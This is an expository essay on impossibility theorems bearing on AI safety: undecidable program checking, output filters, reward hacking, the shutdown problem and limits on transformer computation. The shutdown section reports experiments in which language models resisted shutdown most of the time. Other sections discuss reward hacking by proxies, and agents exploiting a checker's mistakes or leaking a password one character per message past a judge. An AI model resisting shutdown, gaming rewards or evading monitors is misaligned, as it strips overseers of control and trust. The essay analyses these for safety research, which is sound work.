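Gatekeepers often limit how long a program may run. If the limit is T steps, anyone can find out whether the program performs B within that limit by running it for T steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where B has no effect. It is harder to determine whether a checker can get the answer faster by reading the code.

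For some programs, Pérez-Acle proves, it cannot. Take any checker that always finishes, and write a program $d_T$ that runs the checker on $d_T$ itself with the limit T. If the verdict is "permitted", $d_T$ performs B. If the verdict is "forbidden", it does nothing. A verdict that arrives well before step T is therefore wrong, whichever it is. If the checker is always correct, the number of steps $t$ that it takes on $d_T$ must satisfy

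$$t \ge T/c$$

for large T, where $c$ is a constant that depends on the checker and on how efficiently one program can run another. This version assumes that running another program slows it down by no more than a constant factor. Meanwhile $d_T$ stays short, because it needs only enough space to write down the number T. A limit of a trillion steps takes 40 bits.

Pérez-Acle tested this on eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker ran each program for the whole limit, and it was right every time. The other seven were wrong about their own adversary at every limit. One of them searched the code for the name of the forbidden operation. Another ran the program for half the limit, and its adversary performed B a few steps after the checker had finished.

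The same argument applies to finite computers. A program with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ states, so if it has not performed B after $2^m$ steps, it has repeated a state and never will perform B. But a checker that is right about all such programs needs on the order of $2^m$ steps for some of them, and more than roughly $m$ bits of memory. These bounds apply to checkers that are right about every program of a given size. A particular large program may have a short proof of safety, so judging it doesn't always take a larger computer.

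A checker that is faster than the sandbox on every program must sometimes abstain or make mistakes. The sandbox also removes the need for prediction if it blocks B when the program attempts it.

### Lists that contain everything they must

A gatekeeper rarely has a duty to admit every safe program. Pérez-Acle therefore separates the programs that it must admit, O, from all the programs that it may admit, P. It needs a set A with

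$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P,$$

so that A contains everything that the gatekeeper must admit and nothing forbidden. If some procedure decides membership of A, the gatekeeper can give a verdict on every program. If A is only confirmable, the gatekeeper will eventually admit everything in A but may keep other programs waiting forever.

Suppose the gatekeeper may admit only programs with two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. It can recognise these by their form, and all of them obey the three rules. Programmers use less restrictive gatekeepers every day. For example, the Linux kernel has a verifier for small extensions called eBPF programs. The verifier admits only the programs it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof of its safety, and the gatekeeper only has to check it.

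At the other extreme, if the gatekeeper must admit every safe program, then A has to equal P, and the impossibility returns. In practice, it matters how many useful programs a workable list leaves out. Pérez-Acle measured this for a very crude list, which admits a system only if B appears nowhere in it, by trying it on every possible system in a simple class of finite models. The list admitted no unsafe systems, but it admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones with three states and only 47.3 per cent of those with five. Exact methods exist for finite models, so undecidability didn't force this loss, but the result shows how quickly a simple list can become too strict. A better list takes more work, and no list that a machine can check will be complete for programs in general.

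### How often random programs cause trouble

Undecidability is a worst-case result. To find out how often hard cases come up, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. He then ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if B had not occurred.

An 8-step test caught every unsafe program with 4 instructions but missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24. At that length, a 16-step test missed 2.9 per cent and a 32-step test missed 0.2 per cent. Across the whole population, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. At every program length, the median unsafe program first performed B between steps 2 and 6.

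The absence of misses at 128 steps is less impressive because Pérez-Acle counted a program only if he could establish its true status, for instance by seeing it halt or return to an earlier state. He left out the unresolved programs, which could include some that perform B only after an extremely long computation.

For confidentiality, by contrast, longer tests stopped permitting leaky programs, but from 64 steps onwards they still forbade between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant ones, depending on program length. With a limit of 4,096 steps, the test wrongly forbade 5,434 programs. All of them publish the same endless sequence for both values of the secret bit, but at different speeds. However high the limit is, one sequence is longer than the other when the test stops, so the program appears to leak.

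Hard cases for the safety rule are therefore rare in this population, but anyone who knows the checker can write one on purpose. Pérez-Acle stresses that the population is not a sample of deployed agents and that other populations would give other rates. Code from an AI agent is longer than a random program and has a purpose, and it may come from a system that has learned what its checker lets through. The figures from random programs are little help in that last case, because such a system would exploit the mistakes of a fast checker.

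### Restricted classes and output filters

Undecidability implies only that some questions about a sufficiently powerful system have no general method of solution. Other questions about the same system can be easy. An interpreter that can run any program, but pauses after every million steps until someone presses a key, is as powerful as a computer can be, and anyone can predict that it will pause. Some writers draw much stronger conclusions. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Gödel's theorems and the halting problem that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably, which does not follow.

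Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He concedes that people can verify a fixed noughts-and-crosses program from its source code, and he calls such a program safe in every sense. His argument focuses on what he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, so the disagreement is about which systems between these extremes people can verify.

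Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted classes of programs can help. They argue that superintelligent machines would use programming languages that can express any computation, and would take the state of the world as input. In the first point, they confuse a language with the programs written in it. Such a language can also express programs that are easy to verify, and developers can choose to write those. The second point is stronger, because a proof has to cover every input, and nobody has a precise description of every state of the world.

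In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept the impossibility theorem for arbitrary AI systems. They propose building systems only from a finite set of components that provably have the desired property, combined in ways that preserve it. By induction, every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. The property they use as an example is halting. One layer of a feed-forward network does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, so any finite stack of layers also stops.

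If every input has the same length of $L$ bits, one can then run the network on all $2^L$ inputs and check each output. That makes the question decidable, though hardly practical, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. (Better methods of checking neural networks exist, but they have limits of their own.)

A checker needs the fixed input length as well as the guarantee of halting. Pérez-Acle describes a program that takes any number n, runs M on w for n steps, and outputs 1 if M halts within that time and 0 otherwise. This program halts on every input, but it obeys the rule "always output 0" if and only if M never halts on w, so no checker can judge all programs of this kind.

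Agents that run in a loop can also lose the guarantee of halting. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, points out that a language model is not guaranteed to stop if it must first produce an end-of-text marker. Developers solve this by capping the length of each reply. But agents also run the model in an outer loop, and the whole system may run forever unless that loop is capped too. Melo and colleagues also caution that even when alignment is decidable, the check may show that the system is misaligned.

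Because nobody can test every input, Melo and colleagues suggest a filter. They assume a judge function $J(i, o)$ that returns "true" if output $o$ is acceptable for input $i$. The system runs $J$ on each output before returning it, and if $J$ returns "false", the system returns a harmless standard output instead. Every output the system returns therefore satisfies $J$. The proof requires only that the model and $J$ always halt and that every input has some acceptable standard output. Like a sandbox that blocks B, the filter changes what the system does, so nobody has to predict the model's behaviour. It would make all of Pérez-Acle's always-halting programs obey the rule "always output 0", although no checker can determine which of them already obey it.

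The filter is entirely convincing when the rule concerns only the output and is easy to state. In one of the paper's examples, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat, and a final step forces the number to lie between 0 and 1. But when the output is itself a program, as with the AI assistant that writes code for a gatekeeper, the filter leaves the judge function to determine whether that program will ever perform B. No procedure can do this for every program. The judge function can fall back on a list of recognisably safe programs or on a time limit, with the drawbacks of each.

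For ordinary text, the judge may halt without trouble and still be wrong about what matters. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining $J$. A judge that searches for a customer's password will block the exact string but allow the same password spelled backwards. It can also fail in a loop because it judges one output at a time, so an agent that reveals one character of the password in each message passes every check. A judge that reads all the messages together could catch this, but someone would first have to specify which combinations of harmless-looking messages amount to a leak.

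## Proofs that desired properties cannot be held together

Some impossibility theorems show that no system can meet all of a set of conditions, say A, B and C. Every system therefore fails at least one, but the theorem does not determine which, and different systems can fail different ones. To conclude that no system meets C, one must also show that every system meets A and B. People often skip this step because they take A and B for granted and were only unsure about C. Physicists have done this with some well-known impossibility theorems, which they call no-go theorems.

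### Two no-go theorems in physics

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, divides a no-go theorem into five parts:

- The goal is what physicists want to achieve, or want to rule out.
- The physical assumptions are claims about the world, such as the conservation of energy.
- The mathematical structure represents those assumptions, and includes the methods of proof.
- The framework is the setting of the proof, which may be pure mathematics, a physical theory or a simplified model.
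- The background consists of well-supported claims that the proof doesn't use but that physicists don't want to contradict.

A no-go theorem shows that the physical assumptions, expressed in the chosen structure and framework, contradict the goal or the background. Physicists can remove the contradiction by changing any of these five parts, but they often give up the goal because they regard the other four as established physics.

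Dardashti's first example concerns quantum mechanics, which predicts only the probabilities of most measurement results. Some physicists hoped to add hidden variables, further quantities that would determine each result in advance. In 1932 John von Neumann claimed to have proved this impossible, and for about thirty years physicists treated the question as closed. Grete Hermann objected in 1935 that one of his assumptions was equivalent to his conclusion. In 1963 two physicists who didn't know of her objection called the proof decisive. John Bell also criticised the proof in 1966 and later called it foolish.

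In quantum mechanics, the average of the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure both quantities at once. Von Neumann's disputed assumption is that the same holds for states in which hidden variables fix every result. In such a state the average of a quantity is its value, so the values would have to add up, and they can't. In suitable units, measuring an electron's spin in one direction gives +1 or −1, and so does measuring it at right angles to that. Measuring the sum of the two, which takes a third experiment, gives $+\sqrt{2}$ or $-\sqrt{2}$, and no two numbers that are each +1 or −1 add up to either. But a hidden-variable theory only has to reproduce the quantum averages, so its individual values need not add up. Bohmian mechanics is one such theory. Even so, the philosopher Jeffrey Bub argued in 2010 that Bell had misread von Neumann and that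 the proof does establish something important about hidden variables.

Dardashti's main example concerns symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws of physics the same. External symmetries, such as rotations, act on space and time. Internal symmetries act on other properties, for instance by exchanging protons and neutrons, which respond equally to the strong nuclear force. In the 1960s physicists wanted to merge the two kinds into one larger symmetry in which they affect each other. Protons and neutrons have different masses, but they should have exactly the same mass if the two kinds of symmetry merely exist side by side.

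Several no-go theorems followed. In 1964 McGlinn ruled out one way of merging the symmetries. A year later O'Raifeartaigh dropped McGlinn's most restrictive assumption and found that some mergers were mathematically possible, but he argued that they made no physical sense. One of them needed more than four dimensions of space and time. In 1967 Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved, from five conditions on particles and their collisions, that internal and external symmetries can coexist but cannot be merged. Most work on merging the symmetries stopped after that.

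Their proof also used an assumption they had not listed, that a Lie algebra describes the symmetries. In a Lie algebra, the basic operations combine through differences of the form $AB - BA$. In the early 1970s, three groups of physicists working on other problems built theories that also used sums of the form $AB + BA$. Mathematicians had introduced this more general structure, called a graded Lie algebra, in the 1950s. It allows the two kinds of symmetry to merge into what physicists now call supersymmetry, though this does not show that nature has such a symmetry. None of the three groups mentioned the Coleman–Mandula theorem in their first papers.

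Dardashti concludes that people should at first treat no-go theorems as "go theorems", meaning lists of assumptions that one might change to reach the goal. A theorem becomes better evidence that the goal is impossible once people have tried alternative assumptions and still not reached it. He thinks the mathematical structure deserves more attention than it gets, since experiments give little direct support for one structure over a more general one. Nobody can try all the alternatives, because no list of possible structures is complete.

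A theorem's importance also depends on what people want to achieve. Bell's no-go theorem implies that no theory in which causes act only locally can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics. Cuffaro (2016), in *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, argues that some theorems of this kind do not constrain people who only want to build a classical device that reproduces quantum statistics. The same issue comes up with theorems about AI, which often concern goals much stricter than a developer needs.

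### Accurate, trusted and human-level systems

Panigrahy and Sharan's theorem that no AI system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once has the form described above. In another version of the paper, *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), they call an accurate system "safe" and a human-level one an "AGI". The simple proof given earlier requires the AI system to be deterministic and always finish. The general proof drops both requirements by using a log of the system's work.

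Suppose an AI system S has the task of judging whether a program halts on every input. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program D that takes a program P and a log T, which is supposed to record S judging P.

1. If T is not a valid log of S judging P, or does not end with the verdict "P always halts", D returns 0.
2. Otherwise D runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns the word "Not" followed by P's output.

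If S is accurate, D always halts, because checking a log takes finite time and D runs P only if S has found that P always halts. People who trust S can therefore prove that D always halts, but S cannot output that verdict. If it did, there would be a log of the verdict, and D could be run on its own text and that log. D would then have to return "Not" followed by its own output, which is impossible.

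A similar argument applies to finite tasks, much like Pérez-Acle's argument about checkers and time limits. For any limit T, there is a program that, if S is accurate, does not halt within T steps. A person can prove this in a few lines, but S can't output that answer without running for almost T steps. Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a question about whether a path connects two points in a network of size T, which a person can again answer with a short proof but S can answer only after almost T steps.

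Giving up some accuracy doesn't help much. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that are only roughly calibrated. If such a system answers "halts" with probability $p$, then the program halts with a probability within 0.25 of $p$, and the same goes for "does not halt". For every such system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains. Retraining S to give the right answer about D doesn't help either, because the retrained system is a new system with its own D.

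People could instead give up trust, but they would then be relying on a system that they don't assume to be accurate. The strict definition of "human-level" is the condition most open to rejection, because people don't meet it either. Suppose the program in the simple proof uses Alice's verdict instead of an AI system's. If Alice is accurate, she has to say that she doesn't know, but Bob, who trusts her, can prove that the program stops. An accurate and trusted person would therefore not count as human-level. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general.

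### Reward functions that never disagree

In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI agent using a reward function, which specifies how many points each action earns in each state of the environment. A policy specifies how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The policy's value is the average total reward it earns, with later rewards usually counting for less. Developers can rarely write down the true reward function, which captures exactly what they want, so they use a proxy. Reward hacking occurs when the agent gets better by the proxy but worse by the true reward function.

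Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the values under the two functions, this means that there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A pair of reward functions is unhackable if the two never rank any two policies in opposite orders. Ties don't count as disagreements, so a function that gives every policy the same value is unhackable with any other, but it is trivial and useless for training. Two functions are also unhackable if they rank all policies in exactly the same order, in which case they are equivalent. Developers would like a proxy that is simpler than the true reward function but still safe to optimise, so they want a pair that is unhackable, non-trivial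 and not equivalent.

Skalse and colleagues prove that no such pair exists if the agent can choose from all stochastic policies, including those that involve chance. Their example of a cleaning robot shows why chance matters. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy gives no points for the kitchen. If the robot must choose a fixed set of rooms, it has eight policies, and the two functions never rank any two of them in opposite orders. If it can randomise, it could clean only the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, which earns 0.5 points on average under both functions. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 true point but no proxy points. The two functions rank these two policies in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable.

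The proof is simplest for policies that can depend on everything that has happened so far, because the agent can then flip a coin at the start and stick with one of two plans. Suppose that two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable. Then one policy is best under both functions, and another is worst under both. Consider mixtures that follow the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst policy otherwise. As $\lambda$ increases from 0 to 1, the value of the mixture rises steadily from the lowest value to the highest under both functions. Under each function, any policy $\pi$ is therefore exactly as good as some mixture. If the two functions matched $\pi$ to different mixtures, say $\lambda = 0.4$ under the first and $\lambda = 0.6$ under the second, then the mixture with $\lambda = 0.5$ would be better than $\pi$ under the first function and worse under the second, which would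 make the pair hackable. So the two mixtures are always the same, which means that both functions rank policies by the same number $\lambda$ and are equivalent.

For policies that depend only on the current state, Skalse and colleagues describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and treat these frequencies as coordinates in a space. A policy's value is then the sum of its frequencies weighted by the rewards. If the available policies fill a whole region of this space, and the two reward functions are neither trivial nor equivalent, then a small step in some direction from a policy inside the region raises one value and lowers the other. The two functions therefore rank the old and new policies differently. The region can be small, so the argument also covers policies that are close to the best one and policies that are nearly deterministic.

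For finite sets of policies, by contrast, Skalse and colleagues argue that every reward function is unhackable with some other non-trivial, non-equivalent reward function. As the first function changes gradually into its opposite, any comparison between two policies must become a tie before it reverses. Stopping at the first new tie gives a function that reverses none of the original comparisons.

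This theorem turned out to need one more condition. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that if there are only two policies and the first function prefers one of them, a second function can agree, disagree or treat them as tied, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. The same problem arises whenever all the policies lie on a single line in the space described above, because all the ties occur at once. The correction is minor, but this proof also relied on an unstated assumption.

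The condition most open to rejection in the impossibility theorem is "unhackable" itself. A proxy violates it if the proxy and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the difference and however unlikely the agent is to come across those policies. Skalse and colleagues observe that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to solve climate change while it learns to wash dishes. The existence of such a policy would still make its proxy hackable. They call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who optimised hand-made proxies in nine settings and observed reward hacking in five.

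A weaker condition can bring the guarantee back, as a related theorem about world models shows. A world model is an agent's description of how its environment responds to its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, if the available policies fill a region, any non-trivial world model that is not equivalent to the real environment ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The paper then ignores reversals unless both differences exceed some tolerance $\varepsilon$. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1 points, that the agent plans roughly $h$ steps ahead, and that the model's probabilities for what happens next are never off by more than $\delta$. Then no reversal exceeds the tolerance as long as

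$$h < \sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}.$$

If errors are at most one percentage point and the horizon is ten steps, no reversal is larger than 1 point out of a possible 10. At a hundred steps, this bound guarantees nothing, and the paper's exact formula still allows reversals of almost 50 points out of 100.

### Agents that leave the shutdown button alone

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley described the shutdown problem as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, don't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proved theorems to show why this is difficult. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates and criticises one of the theorems.

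In this theorem, an agent can try to prevent the pressing of the button, leave the button alone, or try to press it. Say that the chance of a press is then 10, 50 or 90 per cent. Each outcome leads to what decision theorists call a lottery, a range of possible futures with their probabilities. Let $P$ be the lottery that the agent expects after a press and $U$ the one that it expects otherwise. Thornley makes six assumptions:

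- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of a lottery that it likes better.
- If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind if probability shifts from one to the other.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
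- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only what happens as a result.

He proves from these assumptions that an agent that prefers $U$ to $P$ will reliably try to prevent the press, and that an agent that prefers $P$ to $U$ will try to cause it. By the last assumption, the agent compares its three actions only by their results. Preventing the press gives a 90 per cent chance of $U$, leaving the button alone gives 50 per cent, and pressing it gives 10 per cent. If the agent prefers $U$, it therefore ranks preventing first, by the third assumption.

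To get an agent that leaves the button alone, developers must give up one of the six assumptions or ensure that the agent has no preference between $U$ and $P$. The second option leads to the idea of incomplete preferences. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. For example, an agent might compare a short run, a long run that yields one coin and a long run that yields two. If it is competent, it prefers two coins to one when both runs are long. To leave the button alone, it must have no preference between the short run and either long run. If its preferences are complete, it must then be indifferent between the short run and each long run. By transitivity, it is also indifferent between the two long runs, which contradicts its preference for two coins.

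Completeness, which is not one of the six assumptions above, matters only if developers want an agent with no preference between $U$ and $P$. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. People may be like this too. Someone torn between careers in law and music will probably still be torn if the law firm offers an extra £100 a year. Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) goes further and treats incomplete preferences as a requirement for safe AI.

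Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents along these lines in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the run longer. They measured two things. Neutrality is

$$-\sum_l p_l \log_2 p_l,$$

where $p_l$ is the probability that the run has length $l$. It is highest when every available length is equally likely. Usefulness is the number of coins that the agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a run of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

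Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness leaves out the benefit of a longer run. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An agent that picks each length half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, while one that always picks the long run collects 100, but both get the maximum score for usefulness. Some of this loss is intentional, since Thornley wants to prevent agents from delaying shutdown to collect more coins. But the training also discourages harmless ways of running longer, such as recharging a battery to finish a job, and a neutral agent still delays its shutdown half the time.

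Thorstad would rather reject the last of the six assumptions. Suppose people first ask the agent to shut down. An agent that cares about human preferences is not indifferent between obeying and disobeying, even if the later events are the same. The agent also learns from the request that people expect something bad to happen if it keeps running, which may lead it to prefer $P$. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks.

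This shows that the theorem does not apply to agents that care enough about what people ask, but it leaves open whether developers can reliably build such agents. Thornley argues that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike manipulating shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this particular dislike only if the agent were otherwise willing to ignore people's requests and cause a catastrophe. They disagree about what training produces, which the theorem can't settle.

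Experiments give mixed evidence. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three leading models of 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. In a Google DeepMind follow-up, three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to shut down. These results suggest that models respond to requests as well as to outcomes, as Thorstad expects. But the wording may also have changed what the models expected to happen, and nothing catastrophic was at stake.

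### Predictions about systems nobody has tested

If a system meets all but one of the conditions in such a theorem, it must violate the remaining one. This is true of every system in the class the theorem covers, including those that nobody has tested or built. Sometimes the proof also identifies a case in which the violation occurs. Given the code of an accurate AI system that always finishes, Panigrahy and Sharan's method produces a program that the system will fail to judge, so we can identify the failure without running the system.

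Running the system on that program is still worthwhile, because it shows which condition fails. In the simple version of the proof, any verdict the system gives is wrong, so the system is not accurate. If the system abstains and people trust it, it is not human-level.

Making a prediction from such a theorem requires first establishing that the system meets the other conditions. Accuracy covers every instance of a task, so correct answers alone can't prove it. Trust is easier to establish, but people can trust an inaccurate system, and the theorem doesn't imply that such a system will miss anything.

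The conditions of the reward-hacking theorem are easier to check in a simulator, where developers define the states, actions and available policies. Finding two policies that are tied under one reward function but not under another is enough to show that the two functions are not equivalent. But the theorem also assumes that some reward function captures what people want. Critics dispute this assumption, and no experiment on the agent can establish it. Thornley's assumptions are hard to check because they cover every option an agent could ever face, and an experimenter can observe only a limited number of choices.

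A theorem that assumes an agent's preferences are always transitive implies nothing about an agent whose preferences are transitive 99.9 per cent of the time. Its conclusion might be almost true of that agent or completely false, and it takes another theorem to determine which. Theorems that tolerate small departures from their assumptions, such as the versions for calibrated systems and for small reversals, are therefore more useful for predictions about real systems.

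In another approach, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the training situations. They then consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or carry on. If the agent cares enough about the distant future, swapping two rewards can turn any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours carrying on. Both functions are equally likely, and there can be many such swaps, so the agent will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad objects that training does affect behaviour in new situations. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. His objection seems right about current models, which apply what they learn to new cases, though not perfectly. Without the assumption of equal probability, the swaps show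 only that some reward functions consistent with training would lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

Developers can also choose a design that meets some conditions and deliberately violates another. For example, they can restrict an agent to a short list of fixed policies, so that the impossibility theorem about reward hacking no longer applies. If they can measure the true reward, they can then compare the proxy with it for every pair of policies on the list. The drawback is that the agent can't do anything that isn't on the list.

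## Proofs that a model cannot compute something

A theorem that a model cannot compute something could be evidence of safety. If some harm requires a computation that an architecture cannot perform, no prompt can make a model with that architecture cause the harm, whatever its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Tests alone can't establish this. The best-known theorems of this kind concern what a transformer, the design behind most current language models, can compute in a single forward pass, which produces one token.

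### Why one pass has a fixed number of steps

A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends all the vectors through a fixed stack of layers. For every position in the text, a layer first uses an operation called attention to compute a weighted average of the vectors at other positions, giving more weight to those that match better. The layer then applies the same function to the result at each position. It handles all positions at once, so a longer prompt gives each layer more vectors to process but doesn't add layers. A model with 60 layers takes 60 rounds to process a prompt, whether it has ten tokens or 100,000.

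Complexity theorists analyse this kind of computation with circuits, which are loop-free networks of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth therefore measures how many steps must happen one after another, however many gates run in parallel. A threshold gate reads any number of bits and checks either whether at least $k$ of them are 1 or whether at most $k$ are.

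TC0 is the class of yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth can solve. Each input length has its own circuit, and the number of gates may grow no faster than a power of the input length. Roughly, these are the problems that enough processors working in parallel can solve in a constant number of steps. Theorists usually also require that a single program with very little memory can write out all the circuits. Without this requirement, the circuit for each length could contain the answer to a different halting question, and the class would include undecidable problems.

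Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that every log-precision transformer falls within TC0. "Log-precision" means that, for an input of $n$ tokens, each value inside the transformer has at most $c \log_2 n$ bits, for some constant $c$. A function of $c \log_2 n$ bits has only $n^c$ possible inputs, so a circuit three gates deep can hold a complete table of its results. Only the sums over all $n$ positions have too many input bits for such a table, and threshold gates can compute these sums, with rounding, at a fixed depth.

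The proof then uses mathematical induction over the layers. Each layer takes three tables, for the matching scores, the weighting and the final function, and two sums, one to make the weights add up to 1 and one to form the average. The step that turns tokens into vectors takes one more table. A transformer with $d$ layers therefore has a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

The input length $n$ does not appear in this formula. The weights do not appear either, so training cannot take a transformer outside the class.

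### Five balls and a long list of swaps

Five balls, numbered 1 to 5, are in a row. If we swap the balls in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, the row changes from 12345 to 32145, then to 32541 and finally to 34521, so ball 5 ends up in place 3. The order matters, because doing the second swap before the first would put ball 5 in place 1. Each instruction in such a list is a permutation, meaning a rearrangement of the five places, and the task is to compose the whole list into one permutation.

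The obvious method takes one step per instruction, but it is quicker to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, keeping them in order. A list of 1,000 instructions takes ten rounds, and doubling the list adds only one more. Problems that circuits can solve this quickly, using ordinary two-input gates and a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length, form a class called NC1.

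Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, and most complexity theorists believe that NC1 contains other problems too, though nobody has proved it. As Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) explain in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Barrington proved in 1989 that composing a list of permutations of five items is complete for NC1, which means that every problem in NC1 has a simple translation into it. A fixed-depth threshold circuit for composing permutations would therefore provide one for every problem in NC1, and the two classes would be the same. So if TC0 differs from NC1, composing permutations is outside TC0, and no log-precision transformer with fixed weights and layers can do it correctly for lists of every length in one pass.

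According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), composing permutations of five or more items is complete for NC1. Some lists of changes are much easier to track. For example, threshold circuits of fixed depth can find out whether a light is on after a series of switch flips, because they only need to check whether the number of flips is odd.

Merrill and colleagues show that more familiar tasks can be just as hard. They translate permutations of five items into chess moves, so working out the final position from a long list of moves is just as hard if the list gives only the squares that each piece leaves and reaches. Running a program that swaps variables or following a story in which people trade coins can also be as hard.

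The limit also provably applies to several state-space models, such as Mamba. These models carry a running state from token to token, so many researchers had expected them to do better. In experiments, neither these models nor transformers learned to compose permutations with a fixed number of layers, but a simple recurrent network did so with one layer.

Merrill and Sabharwal had speculated that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer, including ones not yet invented, would have similar limits. But Merrill and colleagues found that a state-space model could learn the task in one layer after a small change that made its state update depend on the input in a richer way. They describe the changed model as similarly parallelisable. The prediction is safe only if "as easy to run in parallel" means that the number of parallel steps does not grow with the length of the input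 at all.

### How written steps remove the limit

Language models usually write many intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer, and each new pass reads the tokens from earlier passes. Five balls have only 120 possible arrangements, so a model could use one token for each. On every pass it would read the last arrangement it wrote, look up the next instruction and write the new arrangement. Each pass then applies only one permutation, so a list of $n$ takes $n$ passes. The written tokens store the arrangement between passes, as a recurrent network's state would.

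Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out how much different numbers of written steps add:

- If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, they add little.
- If it grows in proportion to the input length, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads its input once and has a fixed number of states. This is enough to compose permutations.
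- If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power.

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist in a model with an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling vectors, but they do not prove that training finds those weights. A limit on the number of written steps still restricts what a model can do. For example, a transformer that writes about $n$ steps cannot solve a problem that takes a Turing machine much more than $n^2$ steps.

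Experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) match the theory. Transformers trained on inherently serial tasks without a chain of thought needed very many layers or failed. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC0. With an unlimited chain of thought, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, so questions about their behaviour can be undecidable.

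A model can also get around the limit without writing out its steps. If it can run code, it can write a short program to compose the permutations and read the result. Memory that lasts between calls has a similar effect, as does a program that calls the model repeatedly. In all these cases, the theorem still holds for a single pass but doesn't apply to the whole system.

### Conjectures, and limits that need none

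If someone proved that TC0 equals NC1, the argument about permutations would fail. Arguments about harder problems could survive, because they rest on weaker conjectures. For example, solving systems of linear equations is complete for P, so transformers cannot do it in one pass at every length unless TC0 equals P. But any such argument about a problem in P needs some conjecture of this sort, because nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0, as Merrill and colleagues point out.

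One unconditional limit concerns the permanent of a table of numbers. To compute it, one takes every way of choosing one entry from each row and each column, multiplies the chosen entries, and adds up the products. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the permanent is $ad + bc$. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Allender that the permanent is outside a version of TC0 with a stricter rule about how programs write out the circuits. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) shows that log-precision transformers fall within this stricter version too. Together, the two results prove that no log-precision transformer can compute the permanent for tables of every size in one pass. Nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to do it either, so this limit helps little in deciding whether a model is safe.

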